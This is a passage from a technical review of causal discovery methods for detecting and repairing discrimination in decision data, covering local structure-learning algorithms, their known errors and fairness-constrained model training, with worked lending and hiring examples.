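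### Repairing the decisions

An auditor who finds discrimination may also have to remove it from the data before someone trains a model on them. Zhang and colleagues do this by changing only the decision's probability table, P(y | x, q), where q stands for the values of Y's other parents. A model trained on the new data should then learn the corrected rule. Their algorithm chooses the new table P′ that minimises

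Σ (P′(v) − P(v))², summed over every combination v of values of all the variables,

while keeping the direct effect and the redlining effect at or below a threshold τ. It applies both limits to the change from x₀ to x₁ and to the change from x₁ to x₀, and then generates a new dataset from the modified network.

The algorithm was tested on the Adult census data, with sex as X, income as Y, marital status as the redlining variable and a threshold of τ = 0.05. It reduced the direct effect from 0.025 to 0.013 and the redlining effect from 0.175 to 0.049. Two classifiers trained on the repaired data also stayed below the threshold, with redlining effects of about 0.04. A competing method that altered the input columns reduced the redlining effect to 0.05 in the training data, but the effect rose to about 0.17 in the classifiers' predictions.

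The loan example reveals a weakness in the constraints. With Z → I, equally large groups and τ = 0.05, the solution to the minimisation is:

| Postal code | Income | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not favoured | Low | 10% | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| Not favoured | High | 50% | 63% | 60% | 46% |
| Favoured | Low | 30% | 4% | 40% | 39% |
| Favoured | High | 70% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
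| All | All | 28.8% | 26.2% | 60.8% | 58.3% |

Both effects are now 0.05, as required, but the overall gap is still 32 points and both groups get fewer loans. Among people with low incomes in favoured postal codes, the gap has grown from 10 points to 35. The direct effect is 0.05 only for the mix of postal codes and incomes that Black applicants have. For the mix that white applicants have, being treated as Black lowers the approval rate by 22 points. The constraint in that direction allows this drop because it limits only increases in approval. Limiting the absolute size of each effect in both directions would rule it out.

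The repair also depends on the arrow between postal code and income. Given a graph in which income affects postal code, the algorithm finds the recanting witness and deletes the arrow from postal code to the loan. If postal code actually affects income, the redlining effect of 0.08 through income remains. Given a graph with no arrow between the two, the algorithm would stop when its estimate reached 0.05, but the true effect would be 0.12 if postal code affects income.

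### What the objective needs from the network

The sum in the objective runs over all the variables, including those that have nothing to do with the decision. Let r stand for the values of every recorded variable other than X, Y and the parents of Y. If Y comes last, P(v) equals P(y | x, q) P(x, q, r), and only the first factor changes. The objective therefore becomes

Σ β(x, q) [P′(y | x, q) − P(y | x, q)]², summed over x, q and y,

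with β(x, q) = Σ P(x, q, r)², summed over r. This weight also equals P(x, q)² Σ P(r | x, q)².

The bracket involves only the decision and its parents, but computing the weight β requires the other variables. The last factor in β is the chance that two people drawn at random from the same combination of x and q match on every other column. Suppose two combinations have equally many applicants, but those in the first all come from one region while those in the second are spread evenly over ten. The second combination gets a tenth of the weight, so the algorithm changes that combination's loan rates more readily, even if region has no effect on loans.

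In an earlier paper on direct discrimination alone, *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (2016), Zhang, Wu and Wu use the same weights, with an extra factor for variables that come after the decision. They conclude that local discovery cannot improve this algorithm because the objective needs information about the whole network. More precisely, the objective needs the joint distribution of all the columns but not the direction of the arrows among them, so Z → I and I → Z give identical weights. An auditor could in principle count the shares in the records directly, but with many columns almost every record is unique and the counts become unreliable. A learned network helps by breaking the joint distribution into smaller tables.

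A different measure of distance removes even this requirement. If the algorithm minimises the sum of absolute differences, the probabilities of the other variables add up to one within each combination, so the weight is P(x, q). Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio P(v)/P′(v), also removes the requirement, because every factor except the decision's table cancels. Both objectives still compare the full joint distributions, but the auditor can compute them from the decision and its parents.

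Wu and colleagues in effect test such an objective in their work on rankings. They convert each person's rank to a score and change the average score for each combination of x and q as little as possible, relative to the variance of the scores. The objective uses no other variables. But to limit redlining, they still have to sort the children of X by whether they lead to Y through a redlining variable, and they need the probability tables of the mediators. A parents-only objective therefore allows local repair of direct discrimination but not of redlining.

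The 2016 paper also gives a local repair for direct discrimination. For each combination q of values of the decision's other parents, the repair compares the two groups. If the gap exceeds τ, it changes randomly chosen decisions until the gap is at most τ. Zhang and colleagues say local discovery can supply the parents for this repair. They compared the repair with the network-based method on 60,421 records from the Dutch census, where the other parents of occupation were education and age.

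| Method | Decisions changed | Distortion (chi-squared) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 8,776 | 3,478 | 735.8 |
| Parents only | 8,838 | 8,771 | 0.2 |

The local method changed almost the same number of decisions but distorted the data about two and a half times as much, as measured by chi-squared. Neither time includes the 140 seconds PC took to learn the graph. On the Adult data, every other column was a parent of income, so local discovery could not have ruled any out.

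### When direct discrimination is the only claim

A plaintiff can ignore the arrow between postal code and income if the only claim is that the lender used race itself. Zhang and colleagues prove in the 2016 paper that the parents of Y are enough to judge direct discrimination. Any other valid way of dividing the applicants produces gaps that are weighted averages of the gaps within combinations of the parents' values. If every gap within those combinations is below the threshold, no coarser comparison can produce a gap above it.

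The converse is not true, as their example of university admissions shows. In computer science, 38% of women and 38% of men get in. But among applicants with low test scores, 30% of women and 36% of men get in, and among those with high scores, 50% of women and 40% of men do. Both gaps appear when we compare applicants by subject and test score, the two other parents of admission, but not when we compare them by subject alone.

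Plečko and Bareinboim call the absence of a direct effect the minimal fairness requirement, which corresponds to the legal doctrine of disparate treatment. Maasch and colleagues focus on direct discrimination partly because assessing it requires less knowledge of the graph. This is a good reason to start with direct discrimination, provided the records include every parent of the decision.

But we can learn little about the other routes from a direct effect below the threshold. In the Adult data, the direct effect of sex on income was below the threshold even before the repair, while the effect through marital status was well above it. In the Dutch data, the direct effect was above the threshold, at 0.220, and the effect through marital status was below it, at 0.001. If the lender in the loan example removed race from its rule and changed nothing else, the direct effect would be zero, but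 white applicants would still get loans 22 percentage points more often than Black applicants.

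## How local methods return wrong parents or directions

All these limits apply even when the list of parents is correct. A local method can also return a wrong list or point an arrow the wrong way, often without warning. Some of these errors come from the data, and others from mistakes in the published algorithms.

### When a distant collider sets the direction

Suppose sex and age affect education, education affects occupation, occupation affects income, and income affects a loan decision. Race, the protected attribute, affects education, occupation, income and the loan decision. An auditor wants to find the parents of the loan decision but doesn't know the time order of the variables.

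The loan's two neighbours, race and income, are also neighbours of each other, so they form no unshielded collider at the loan. The only unshielded colliders are at education, where race, sex and age meet. Once the auditor finds them, Meek's rules orient education → occupation, then occupation → income, then income → loan. The last arrow therefore depends on tests of variables such as sex and age, which are not neighbours of the loan. If the lender had recorded neither sex nor age, every edge would stay undirected, however many records there were.

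A local search that starts at the loan must reach those variables before it can direct any edges. Here that takes three steps, and by then the search has covered all seven columns. Searches spread similarly in larger graphs. If each variable has three neighbours, a search can visit up to 13 variables within two steps and 40 within three, according to a formula from Loranchet and Assaad. Their proof that LocPC-CDE is correct also covers the case where the search ends only after learning the whole CPDAG.

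The undirected edges matter because, by Flanagan's theorem, a CPDAG determines the controlled direct effect of a neighbour X on Y only if no undirected edge touches Y. In the original loan example, suppose the auditor knows that race and postal code came before the loan but not whether the recorded income did. The records are consistent with either direction between income and the loan. If income influenced the loan, the auditor should hold income fixed, and the direct effect is 0.10. If a business loan raised the applicant's income, the auditor should not hold income fixed, and the effect is 0.14.

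If the auditor knows that the decision came last, the problem at Y disappears. In the longer example, race and income must then be parents of the loan, and the auditor needs no further search. But this knowledge does not determine the directions of the edges between education, occupation and income. To estimate the effect that runs through occupation, the auditor still needs the distant colliders or a fuller time order.

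One warning sign is a search that has visited most of the columns and still leaves an edge at Y undirected. A search without this sign can still be wrong. Loranchet and Assaad found that methods tend to direct or delete too many edges, which is why they so often failed to recognise an undetermined effect in the simulations described earlier. An auditor should therefore trace each arrow at Y back to the collider that determined its direction, and rely on dates instead wherever they exist.

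LocPC-CDE can also stop too early. Suppose the lender recorded age but not sex. Race and age are independent, so race → education ← age is still a collider, and it determines the direction of every edge at the loan. After two steps, age is the only column outside the explored group, and a single edge leads to it. Under the stopping rule as Loranchet and Assaad define it, this is enough for LocPC-CDE to stop and report that the effect can't be determined from the records. One more step would find the collider. Their proof doesn't cover colliders with one parent inside the group and one outside it. An auditor who gets this answer can check it by running PC on the same columns.

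### Why a local search keeps false neighbours

To separate two variables, PC tries conditioning sets drawn from the neighbours of each. Some local versions use only the target's neighbours, so they can keep an edge that should be removed.

In a variant of the hiring example, applicants see their test scores before they choose a department. The arrows are sex → department ← test score, department → hiring and test score → hiring, and the employer ignores sex. A search around sex first finds that sex and test score are independent, so it drops test score from the candidates. It then tries to separate sex from hiring. Fixing department blocks the path through department but opens another, sex → department ← test score → hiring. Fixing test score as well would block that path, but test score is no longer a candidate. The search therefore keeps hiring as a neighbour of sex, which wrongly suggests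 that the employer discriminated.

The false association can be large. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have high scores. 80% of high-scoring men and 60% of low-scoring men apply to the sciences, compared with 60% of high-scoring women and 20% of low-scoring women. The sciences hire 60% of high-scoring applicants and 20% of low-scoring applicants, whatever their sex. Among science applicants, 57% of men and 75% of women have high scores, so the sciences hire 43% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants. The gap disappears once the auditor compares applicants with the same score.

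The same search works if it starts from hiring, because department and test score are both neighbours of hiring and stay available. More generally, a target's parents separate it from every non-neighbour that is not its descendant, and the search never drops a parent. A decision that comes last therefore has no false neighbours, and it is safer to search around Y than around X. LocPC-CDE also repeats the tests from the other end of an edge as it moves outward, so any remaining false neighbours are at the outer limit of the search.

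### Errors in LDECC and LDP

Schubert and colleagues found that LDECC can return false neighbours and miss directions that the data determine. They also found that LDP can fail when the true effect is zero. They reproduced each error with the published code and perfect test results, so more data would not prevent these errors.

LDECC would avoid the error in the last example because it starts from the Markov blanket of the target, sex, and hiring is not in that blanket. But if the data also include the title printed on a staff badge, which depends on both sex and hiring, then hiring enters the blanket as another parent of the badge title. The local tests fail to remove it, and LDECC wrongly reports that sex directly affects hiring. Two newer algorithms for data with hidden variables, MMB-by-MMB and LocICR, keep the same kind of false edge, although LocICR still gives the right causal relation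 in this case.

A programmer can correct the error by making the search try conditioning sets from the whole Markov blanket instead of only the remaining neighbours. An auditor can avoid this false link between X and Y by dropping every column that postdates the decision, because if Y has no recorded effects, it can be in X's Markov blanket only if X is a parent of Y.

The missing direction needs a more complicated graph. Suppose postal code affects education, debts and income. Education and debts also affect income, and all three affect a loan, which then affects a later credit rating. Education and debts are independent once postal code is fixed. PC directs the edge between income and the loan as follows:

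1. Education and debts form a collider at income.
2. Meek's third rule gives postal code → income.
3. Postal code and the loan share no edge, so Meek's first rule gives income → loan.

LDECC correctly labels education and debts as parents of the loan and the credit rating as an effect, but it leaves the edge with income undirected. Its rules look for variables that can be separated from the target, and education and debts cannot be, because both are neighbours of the loan. The undirected edge contradicts the claim by Gupta and colleagues that LDECC directs every edge at the target that can be directed. An auditor who counts only directed parents would leave income out. Running PC or supplying the time order solves the problem.

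LDP's error affects lenders who do not discriminate. Suppose place of birth affects both an applicant's religion and loans, parents' religion affects the applicant's religion, and income affects loans. The applicant's religion has no effect on loans. LDP should adjust for place of birth and find an effect of zero. But it needs an instrument, which it identifies partly by its association with the outcome. Parents' religion could be associated with loans only if the applicant's religion affected loans, which it does not. LDP therefore finds no instrument and reports that it cannot identify a valid adjustment set.

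The result is a false warning rather than a false number, but it could still distort a large study. A regulator who ran LDP on many lenders and set aside the inconclusive cases would overestimate how common discrimination is. Schubert and colleagues suggest limiting LDP's guarantee to cases where an instrument is associated with the outcome. That corrects the theorem but does not help the innocent lender, whom a simple check would clear. Religion and loans are independent once place of birth is fixed, so under faithfulness religion has no effect on loans.

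### Parents missing from the data

A correct algorithm can still give a misleading answer if the records leave out a parent of the decision. The table shows the apparent direct effect in the original loan example when some columns are missing from the records, for two groups of equal size. The table's last column is for a lender that uses the same rule but ignores race.

| Recorded besides race and the loan | Original lender | Lender that ignores race |
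|---|---|---|
| Postal code and income | 0.10 | 0 |
| Postal code only | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Income only | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Without the income column, the direct effect rises from 0.10 to 0.14 because it now includes the path from race through income alone. An effect is direct only relative to the variables in the graph, so 0.14 is correct in that sense, but it is no longer evidence that the lender used race. With enough records, LD3 would report direct discrimination by a lender that had never looked at race. If the missing parent is a confounder, such as place of birth when X is religion, the figure is not correct even in that sense, because part of it is not an effect of X.

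Maasch and colleagues tested how LD3 copes with such gaps. They simulated data from a graph with 18 variables and a true direct effect of 1.25, and hid one variable at a time. Hiding variables that were not adjacent to Y did no harm, as mentioned earlier. The results for variables adjacent to Y were mixed:

| Hidden variable | Estimated direct effect | Share of returned variables that were correct |
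|---|---|---|
| A confounder | 1.70 | 67% |
| A second confounder | 1.72 | 70% |
| A third confounder | 1.22 | 84% |
| A cause of Y independent of X | 1.26 | 75% |
| A mediator whose own cause was recorded | 1.25 | 100% |

Two of the gaps made the estimate more than a third too high. LD3 still found all the remaining parents, but it also returned false ones because variables connected to the hidden parent stayed associated with Y. In the last row, it returned the cause of the hidden mediator instead, which blocked the same path. Similarly, a lender's records might omit income but include the occupation and hours that determine it.

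LD3 was right to report a direct effect every time, because the simulation always included one. The experiment therefore did not test whether a missing parent can make a fair decision look discriminatory, as it does in the loan example. Nobody can confirm from the records alone that nothing is missing. In their COMPAS analysis, Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved variables might explain some of the apparent effect of race, and that this cannot be settled with the available data. The best remedy is to get the full list of inputs from whoever built the decision system.

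### Local search with hidden causes and selection

If that list is unavailable, the auditor can use a local method that allows for hidden variables. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called LoCaLS. It finds the Markov blanket of the target, runs FCI or a similar algorithm on the blanket, and keeps only the results that a search over all columns would also give. It then repeats this for other variables that could still help determine the direction of an edge at the target.

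Hidden causes make the blanket larger. Besides the usual members, it includes every variable that a chain of ↔ edges connects to the target or to one of its children, and the parents of those variables. Within this blanket, the edges at the target are reliable, because if any set of recorded variables separates the target from another variable, some set inside the blanket does too. Colliders at the target and at a neighbour that the target points into are also reliable. A collider that does not involve the target may be false, so LoCaLS discards it.

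Some real colliders cannot be detected from the target's blanket alone. Suppose income and debts both affect a loan, and are related only because education affects them both. The loan's blanket contains income and debts but not education. No test within this blanket can separate income from debts, so the search joins them with an edge and misses the collider they form at the loan. LoCaLS finds the collider when it moves on to income, because income's blanket includes education.

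Li and colleagues prove that, with perfect tests, LoCaLS gives the same edges and marks at the target as a global search that allows for hidden causes and selection, so it has the same limits as FCI. With the income column missing, LoCaLS would still join race and the loan even if the lender ignored race, and it could not recover the true direct effect. It can represent selection, however, because an edge with a tail at each end can stand for the association between race and age among criminal defendants without making either a cause of the other.

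Li and colleagues tested LoCaLS on random graphs with up to 200 variables, of which 5% were hidden and another 5% determined who entered the sample. With 200 variables, LoCaLS ran fewer than 1,000 tests, while most other methods ran several thousand or more. Its accuracy around the target was similar to or better than that of global methods. On a benchmark network with 724 variables, it finished within a few seconds. All methods became less accurate as the share of hidden or selection variables rose to 20%.

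The simulated data were numerical, with linear effects, which suits how LoCaLS finds a Markov blanket. LoCaLS tests each column against the target with every other column held fixed. This requires few tests, but each can be very weak with categorical data.

### Few tests can be weak tests

LD3 has a similar problem, because its test for a parent holds X and all the other remaining candidates fixed. Maasch and colleagues used a COMPAS sample of 6,150 records. Holding ten yes-or-no variables fixed would divide a sample of this size into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups of about six people each. Their analysis had only seven covariates, but several were counts with many possible values, which can also produce small groups.

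With no other variables held fixed, a standard test at the 1% level would have a 50% chance of detecting a gap of about 3 percentage points in 6,150 records. If the records were split into 1,024 equal groups of about six, the gap would have to be at least 13 points for the same chance of detection, and the approximation behind this figure is unreliable in groups that small. If LD3 misses the association between income and the loan, it drops income from the parents, and the direct effect rises to 0.14, as if nobody had recorded income. If it misses the gap between racial groups in its final test, it clears the lender of direct discrimination.

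An auditor can check for this problem by counting how many groups contain members of both races and both decisions. If few do, the test has little information, and its failure to find an association is weak evidence that none exists. One remedy is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which adds up the gaps across groups before judging whether they could be due to chance. In the example above, it would have an even chance of detecting a gap of about 4 points. But it can miss gaps that point in opposite directions, as in the company that favoured young men and older women, so it is sensible to report both tests.

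Using the same records to choose the parents and to estimate the effect can also make confidence intervals misleading. Loranchet and Assaad recommend using separate parts of the data for discovery and estimation. In the example, an even split would leave about three people per group for the discovery tests, so an auditor who splits the data should also reduce the number of columns.

Methods that run more tests are sometimes more accurate. Schubert and colleagues simulated 10,000 yes-or-no records from random graphs and tried to find the best adjustment set for a total effect. PC ran far more tests than the local methods and was the most accurate. LOAD, their own local method, came second.

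### Precise adjustment sets from local information

Two adjustment sets can both be valid but give estimates of very different precision. Suppose place of birth affects both religion and the bank branch a person uses, and the branch affects the size of a loan. Adjusting for either place of birth or branch removes the confounding. Older local methods for total effects usually choose place of birth because it is a parent of religion in the causal graph.

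Let B and three noise terms e, u and v be independent with variance 1, and treat religion as a numerical score for simplicity:

X = B + e, K = B + u, Y = βX + 2K + v.

In a large sample of n records, the variance of the estimate of β is the residual variance of Y given X and the adjustment set, divided by n times the residual variance of X given the adjustment set.

| Adjustment set | Variance left in Y | Variance left in X | Variance of the estimate |
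|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 5 | 1 | 5/n |
| Branch | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67/n |

Adjusting for place of birth requires 7.5 times as many records for the same precision, because it removes useful variation in X and leaves the differences between branches as noise in Y. The optimal adjustment set is the valid set that gives the estimate the lowest variance in large samples. It tends to contain variables that predict Y well and X poorly.

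The optimal set depends on variables near Y and on which variables descend from X, so it might seem to require the whole graph. LOAD finds it from local searches alone:

1. It finds the parents and undirected neighbours of X. If X and Y are independent given the parents of X, then X has no effect on Y. If they are independent only when the undirected neighbours are also fixed, the data do not determine the effect.
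2. For each undirected neighbour V of X, it tests V against Y while holding fixed X and the parents of V. If any V is still associated with Y, the data do not determine the effect.
3. It tests X against every other variable while holding fixed the parents of X. Any variable that remains associated with X is a possible descendant of X.
4. It removes these possible descendants, except Y, and searches around Y in the remaining columns. The parents of Y that it finds, other than X, are the optimal set.

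In the original hiring example, sex and department share an undirected edge, and sex and hiring are independent once department is fixed. LOAD therefore stops at step 1 and returns both possible sets of parents for sex, one empty and one containing department. If the time order shows that sex came before department, the same reasoning excludes department because it is a descendant of sex, and leaves test score as the optimal adjustment set. Sex has no causes here, so an unadjusted estimate would also be valid, but fixing test score removes some of the noise in hiring.

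Step 2 also shows that the rule for total effects is less strict than the rule for controlled direct effects. An undirected edge at Y always prevents an auditor from determining the direct effect of a neighbour X, whereas an undirected edge at X prevents an auditor from calculating the total effect only if that edge could start a directed path to Y.

Schubert and colleagues prove that with perfect tests and no hidden common causes or selection bias, LOAD always finds the optimal set when the data determine the effect. On simulated linear data with 10,000 records, it recovered this set almost perfectly and did better than PC. It almost never treated an effect as determined when it was not. The next table shows results on MAGIC-NIAB (the genetics network with 44 variables) and Andes (the network of yes-or-no variables). The error is the average absolute difference between the true and estimated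 effects.

| Method | Genetics: tests | Genetics: error | Andes: tests | Andes: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 14,940 | 0.016 | 69,290 | 0.005 |
| SNAP | 2,080 | 0.010 | 24,750 | 0.013 |
| MB-by-MB | 2,360 | 0.007 | 2,770 | 0.004 |
| LDP | 2,490 | 0.009 | 2,860 | 0.004 |
| LOAD | 5,310 | 0.006 | 3,010 | 0.002 |

LOAD had the lowest error on both networks, but on the genetics network its lead over MB-by-MB was tiny compared with the variation between runs. On Andes, its F1 for the optimal set was only 0.05, although every other method scored zero, so its lower error there probably had little to do with finding that set.

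Precision is therefore no longer a good reason to learn the whole graph when an auditor wants a total effect and can rule out hidden common causes. In the worst case, LOAD still has to explore every variable, and with hidden variables there may be no single best adjustment set. Maasch and colleagues leave deriving an optimal set for the weighted controlled direct effect to future work. LOAD doesn't help with the redlining effect, because it removes the mediators without learning which of them affect the others.

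## Measuring and enforcing fairness on a partly known graph

When a method such as LOAD returns several possible sets of parents for X, each set gives its own estimate of the effect of X. An auditor can report all the estimates, and a developer can use them to train a new decision model that stays close to fair whichever graph is true.

### Reporting a range

The simplest procedure is to list every graph in the equivalence class, drop those that contradict prior knowledge, compute the measure in each remaining graph, and report the lowest and highest results.

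Suppose the loan table compares applicants by disability instead of race, x₁ denotes applicants without a disability, and the two groups are the same size. Poor housing or dangerous work can cause a disability, and a disability can affect where people live and what they earn, so the arrows between disability and these factors could point either way. The lender also records whether applicants play a sport. Sports injuries can cause a disability, and a disability can make people stop playing. In the records, among applicants with the same disability status, playing a sport is unrelated to postal code, income and the loan.

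Tests find an edge between disability and each of sport, postal code and income, and another between postal code and income. They cannot direct any of the four. If the loan comes last, eight graphs fit the records:

| Parents of disability | Number of graphs | Total effect on the loan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.32 |
| Sport | 2 | 0.32 |
| Postal code | 1 | 0.14 |
| Income | 1 | 0.18 |
| Postal code and income | 2 | 0.10 |

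The total effect is therefore between 0.10 and 0.32. Even the lowest figure is above the 0.05 threshold that Zhang and colleagues use, so an auditor could report an effect without knowing which graph is right. The range covers only uncertainty about edge directions, which more records would not reduce. Each figure in it also has its own sampling error, so the range is not a confidence interval.

The controlled direct effect is 0.10 in all eight graphs because the loan has the same parents in each. The uncertainty about the total effect comes entirely from the edges at X.

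### Listing only the possible parents of X

The eight graphs give only five rows because the total effect depends only on which variables are parents of X. Holding these parents fixed blocks every non-causal path from X to Y that starts with an arrow into X, because such a path passes through a parent. A collider already blocks any non-causal path that starts with an arrow out of X, and holding the parents fixed does not open that path. An auditor can therefore list the possible parent sets instead of the graphs.

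Maathuis and colleagues published the rule for finding these sets in 2009, as part of a method called IDA. *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on the rule and comes from a different group than LoCaLS. Each set contains the variables that already have an arrow into X, plus any group of X's undirected neighbours in which every two members share an edge. In the example, sport shares no edge with postal code or income, so arrows into disability from sport and either of them would form an unshielded collider, which the tests have ruled out. That leaves five of the eight possible combinations.

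Prior knowledge adds a second condition. Suppose the auditor knows that postal code affects income. Income can then no longer be the only parent of disability, because the graph would contain a cycle from income to disability to postal code and back to income. Fang and He added this check for cycles in 2020. It removes the figure of 0.18 but leaves the range unchanged.

The saving grows quickly with the number of undirected edges. If undirected edges connect every pair among X and nine other variables, the class contains 10! = 3,628,800 graphs but only 2⁹ = 512 possible parent sets for X. The shortcut does not work for the redlining effect, which also depends on arrows between mediators.

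If X has no causes, the only possible parent set is empty. The total effect of X is then the unadjusted difference between the groups, and a model with no total effect must give both groups the same distribution of decisions. A developer can check this without a graph. The methods below are therefore most useful for attributes that have causes, such as disability or religion, or when the model may legally use some of the variables that X affects.

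All four methods assume that the data have no hidden common causes and no selection bias. They concern a model that has not yet been trained, so Ŷ denotes the model's output and Y still denotes the recorded decision it learns from. The developer knows which columns the model uses and so doesn't need to discover the parents of Ŷ, only how X relates to those columns.

### Predicting from variables that X cannot affect

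A model is counterfactually fair if its inputs do not descend from X. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, apply this to a partly directed graph by sorting the other variables into three groups:

- Definite non-descendants do not descend from X in any graph that fits.
- Definite descendants descend from X in every graph that fits.
- Possible descendants descend from X in some of these graphs but not in others.

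A target variable is a definite non-descendant of X if no path could carry an effect from X to it, whichever way the undirected edges point. To separate the other two groups, the method collects the first variable after X on each path to the target that has no shortcut. If X has a definite arrow into any of these first variables, the target is a definite descendant. The target is also a definite descendant if two of the first variables share no edge. Those two cannot both be parents of X, so X must affect at least one of them, and through it the target.

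Suppose the lender in the disability example also records an insurance premium, which depends on sport and income. Sport and income share no edge, so disability affects at least one of them, which makes the premium a definite descendant of disability. Sport, income and postal code are each only possible descendants. The example has no definite non-descendants, so a strictly fair model would have no inputs.

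Zuo and colleagues therefore propose a strict version, which uses only definite non-descendants, and a relaxed one, which adds possible descendants. They tested both on data from random linear graphs. The table shows averages over 100 graphs, each with 10 variables and 20 edges. Error is the root mean squared error, and unfairness is the average change in a person's prediction when X changes.

| Inputs | Error, true equivalence class | Unfairness, true class | Error, learned class | Unfairness, learned class |
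|---|---|---|---|---|
| All columns | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| All except X | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Relaxed version | 1.03 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| Strict version | 1.14 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.08 |

With the true class, the strict version raised the error by 83%. Most of this increase comes from the fairness rule itself, since a model that was given the full graph and used every non-descendant had an error of 1.07. The increase was smaller in larger graphs, at 33% with 40 variables, and almost zero in a test with non-linear data.

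When GES learned the equivalence class from 1,000 records, the strict version was no longer guaranteed to be fair, though it still gave up accuracy. A wrong arrow or a missing edge can make a descendant of X look like a non-descendant, and the method cannot detect the error. The strict version's unfairness was 0.08, about 30% of that of a model using every column. Zuo and colleagues write that the relaxed version changed little when they used a learned graph, but at every graph size its unfairness was between three and just over four times as high as with the true graph.

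Prior knowledge about X helps more than prior knowledge about most other variables. If the developer knows that X has no causes, every edge at X points away from it, and along a path without shortcuts Meek's first rule directs each later edge away from X too. Every other variable is therefore either a definite descendant of X or a definite non-descendant, so the developer can select the same inputs as someone who knew the whole graph, even if many edges elsewhere have no direction.

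Zuo and colleagues used this assumption on records of 395 students, with sex as X and average grade as Y. Their graph contained four descendants of sex: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. Dropping sex and these four variables raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51. Unfairness fell from 0.76 to zero, but they measured it on records simulated from a graph in the same learned class, so this result does not show that the graph is right.

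### Constraining a model that uses every column

A model can also keep the descendants of X as inputs if its training penalises unfairness. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, do this for interventional fairness, which compares groups and needs fewer assumptions than a comparison for each person. Their method minimises

average prediction error + λD,

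where D is the distance between the distributions of Ŷ under do(x₁) and do(x₀). A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The law may also name admissible variables, which the model may use even though X affects them. The interventions then set those variables as well.

The method first adds Ŷ to the graph, with an arrow into it from every other variable. Zuo and colleagues prove that the rest of the partly directed graph remains valid. The records then determine D if and only if no undirected edge joins X or an admissible variable to any variable that is neither X nor admissible. Undirected edges elsewhere don't prevent this, because the method treats the variables they join as a block.

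In the original loan example, race has no causes, but suppose that the direction between postal code and income is unknown. The two form one block, and

P(ŷ | do(x)) = Σ P(z, i | x) P(ŷ | x, z, i),

which gives the same result for either direction. If income is admissible, though, the undirected edge touches a variable that the intervention sets. Under the lender's current rule, giving everyone a high income leaves a racial gap of 0.20 if postal code affects income, and 0.17 if income affects postal code.

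The method estimates the distribution of each block given its parents and generates artificial records under each intervention. It then trains a neural network on the real records, while the penalty compares the network's outputs on the artificial ones.

When the records do not determine D, Zuo and colleagues list the valid ways to direct the edges responsible and average the unfairness over them. For the loan rule in the disability example, the five figures in the first table average 0.21. This average is not a natural best guess, because the data give no reason to think the five possibilities are equally likely. It can also hide a large effect. If the average over five possibilities were 0.05, the effect in the true graph could still be 0.25.

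On simulated data, some values of λ gave error close to that of an unconstrained model and unfairness close to that of a model using only definite non-descendants. These tests used the true equivalence class and enough prior knowledge to determine D. In four other graphs, where the data fitted two to nine possibilities, averaging still let the developer trade accuracy for fairness, but four graphs are too few to show how often this works.

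A lending dataset with 32,581 borrowers shows why someone might prefer this method to dropping columns. Zuo and colleagues took age as X and found that every other column descended from it. The 2022 method would have had no columns left to predict from, while the constrained model could use all of them and still reduce the gap between borrowers aged 23 and 30.

Zuo and colleagues also point out that the controlled direct effect of X on Ŷ, with every other variable fixed, can be computed even if edges at X are undirected, because it depends only on the model. Their method does not cover counterfactual or path-specific fairness, so it cannot limit the redlining effect separately.

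### Limiting the worst case

Li and colleagues replace the average with a maximum. Their method lists the possible parent sets of X and tries to keep the model fair under the worst of them:

1. For each possible parent set m, estimate every person's chance of having each value of X, given the variables in m.
2. Use these chances as weights to estimate the effect τᵢ(m) of X on person i's prediction. If 20% of applicants in a postal code have a disability, each of them counts five times and each other applicant there counts 1.25 times, so both groups represent everyone in that postal code.
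3. Train the model to minimise the sum below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, since changing the model also changes the effects.

The sum is

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ · maxₘ (1/n) Σ max(|τᵢ(m)| − C, 0),

where C is the largest effect the developer will tolerate. For the loan rule in the disability example, the largest effect would be 0.32, so training would work first on the case where disability has no causes or only sport as a cause.

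The method is local only in how it lists the parent sets. In the experiments, PC learned the whole graph first. LOAD can return possible parent sets from a search around X, so a developer could probably avoid learning the rest of the graph, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

They simulated 1,000 records from linear graphs and measured unfairness as the root mean squared difference between predictions under the two interventions. Compared with a model that used every column freely, the method reduced unfairness from 0.195 to 0.119 with 10 variables and raised the error by 8%. With 40 variables, unfairness fell from 0.067 to 0.036 and the error rose by 13%. The differences between this method and its nearest competitors were small compared with the variation between datasets.

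The remaining unfairness probably comes from errors in the learned graphs. Without prior knowledge, these graphs yielded only 27% of the correct adjustment sets, and only 44% of the sets they yielded were correct. When Li and colleagues supplied half of the true arrows, these figures rose to 40% and 74%. Taking the maximum over a list of possible parent sets protects the people affected by the model only if the list includes the true set.

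The real datasets included Adult and COMPAS, but neither records any causes of sex or race, so the list of parent sets has one entry and taking the maximum over it makes no difference. The best real test uses 32,593 records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, with disability as X and final grade as Y. Unfairness fell from 0.088 to 0.024, but a model that ignored the disability column already reached 0.031.

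On all three datasets, the constrained model also had a lower error than the unconstrained one. A constraint cannot improve the best possible fit, so this gain probably came from differences in the models or their training. When Chikahara ran the method on Adult, the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) fell from 0.874 to 0.764.

### Learning a graph over groups of variables

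If the graph over individual variables is too hard to learn, a developer can learn a coarser one. Chikahara divides the variables into groups and uses CLOC, an algorithm Anand and colleagues published in 2025, to learn a CPDAG over the groups. An arrow from one group to another means that at least one variable in the first causes at least one in the second.

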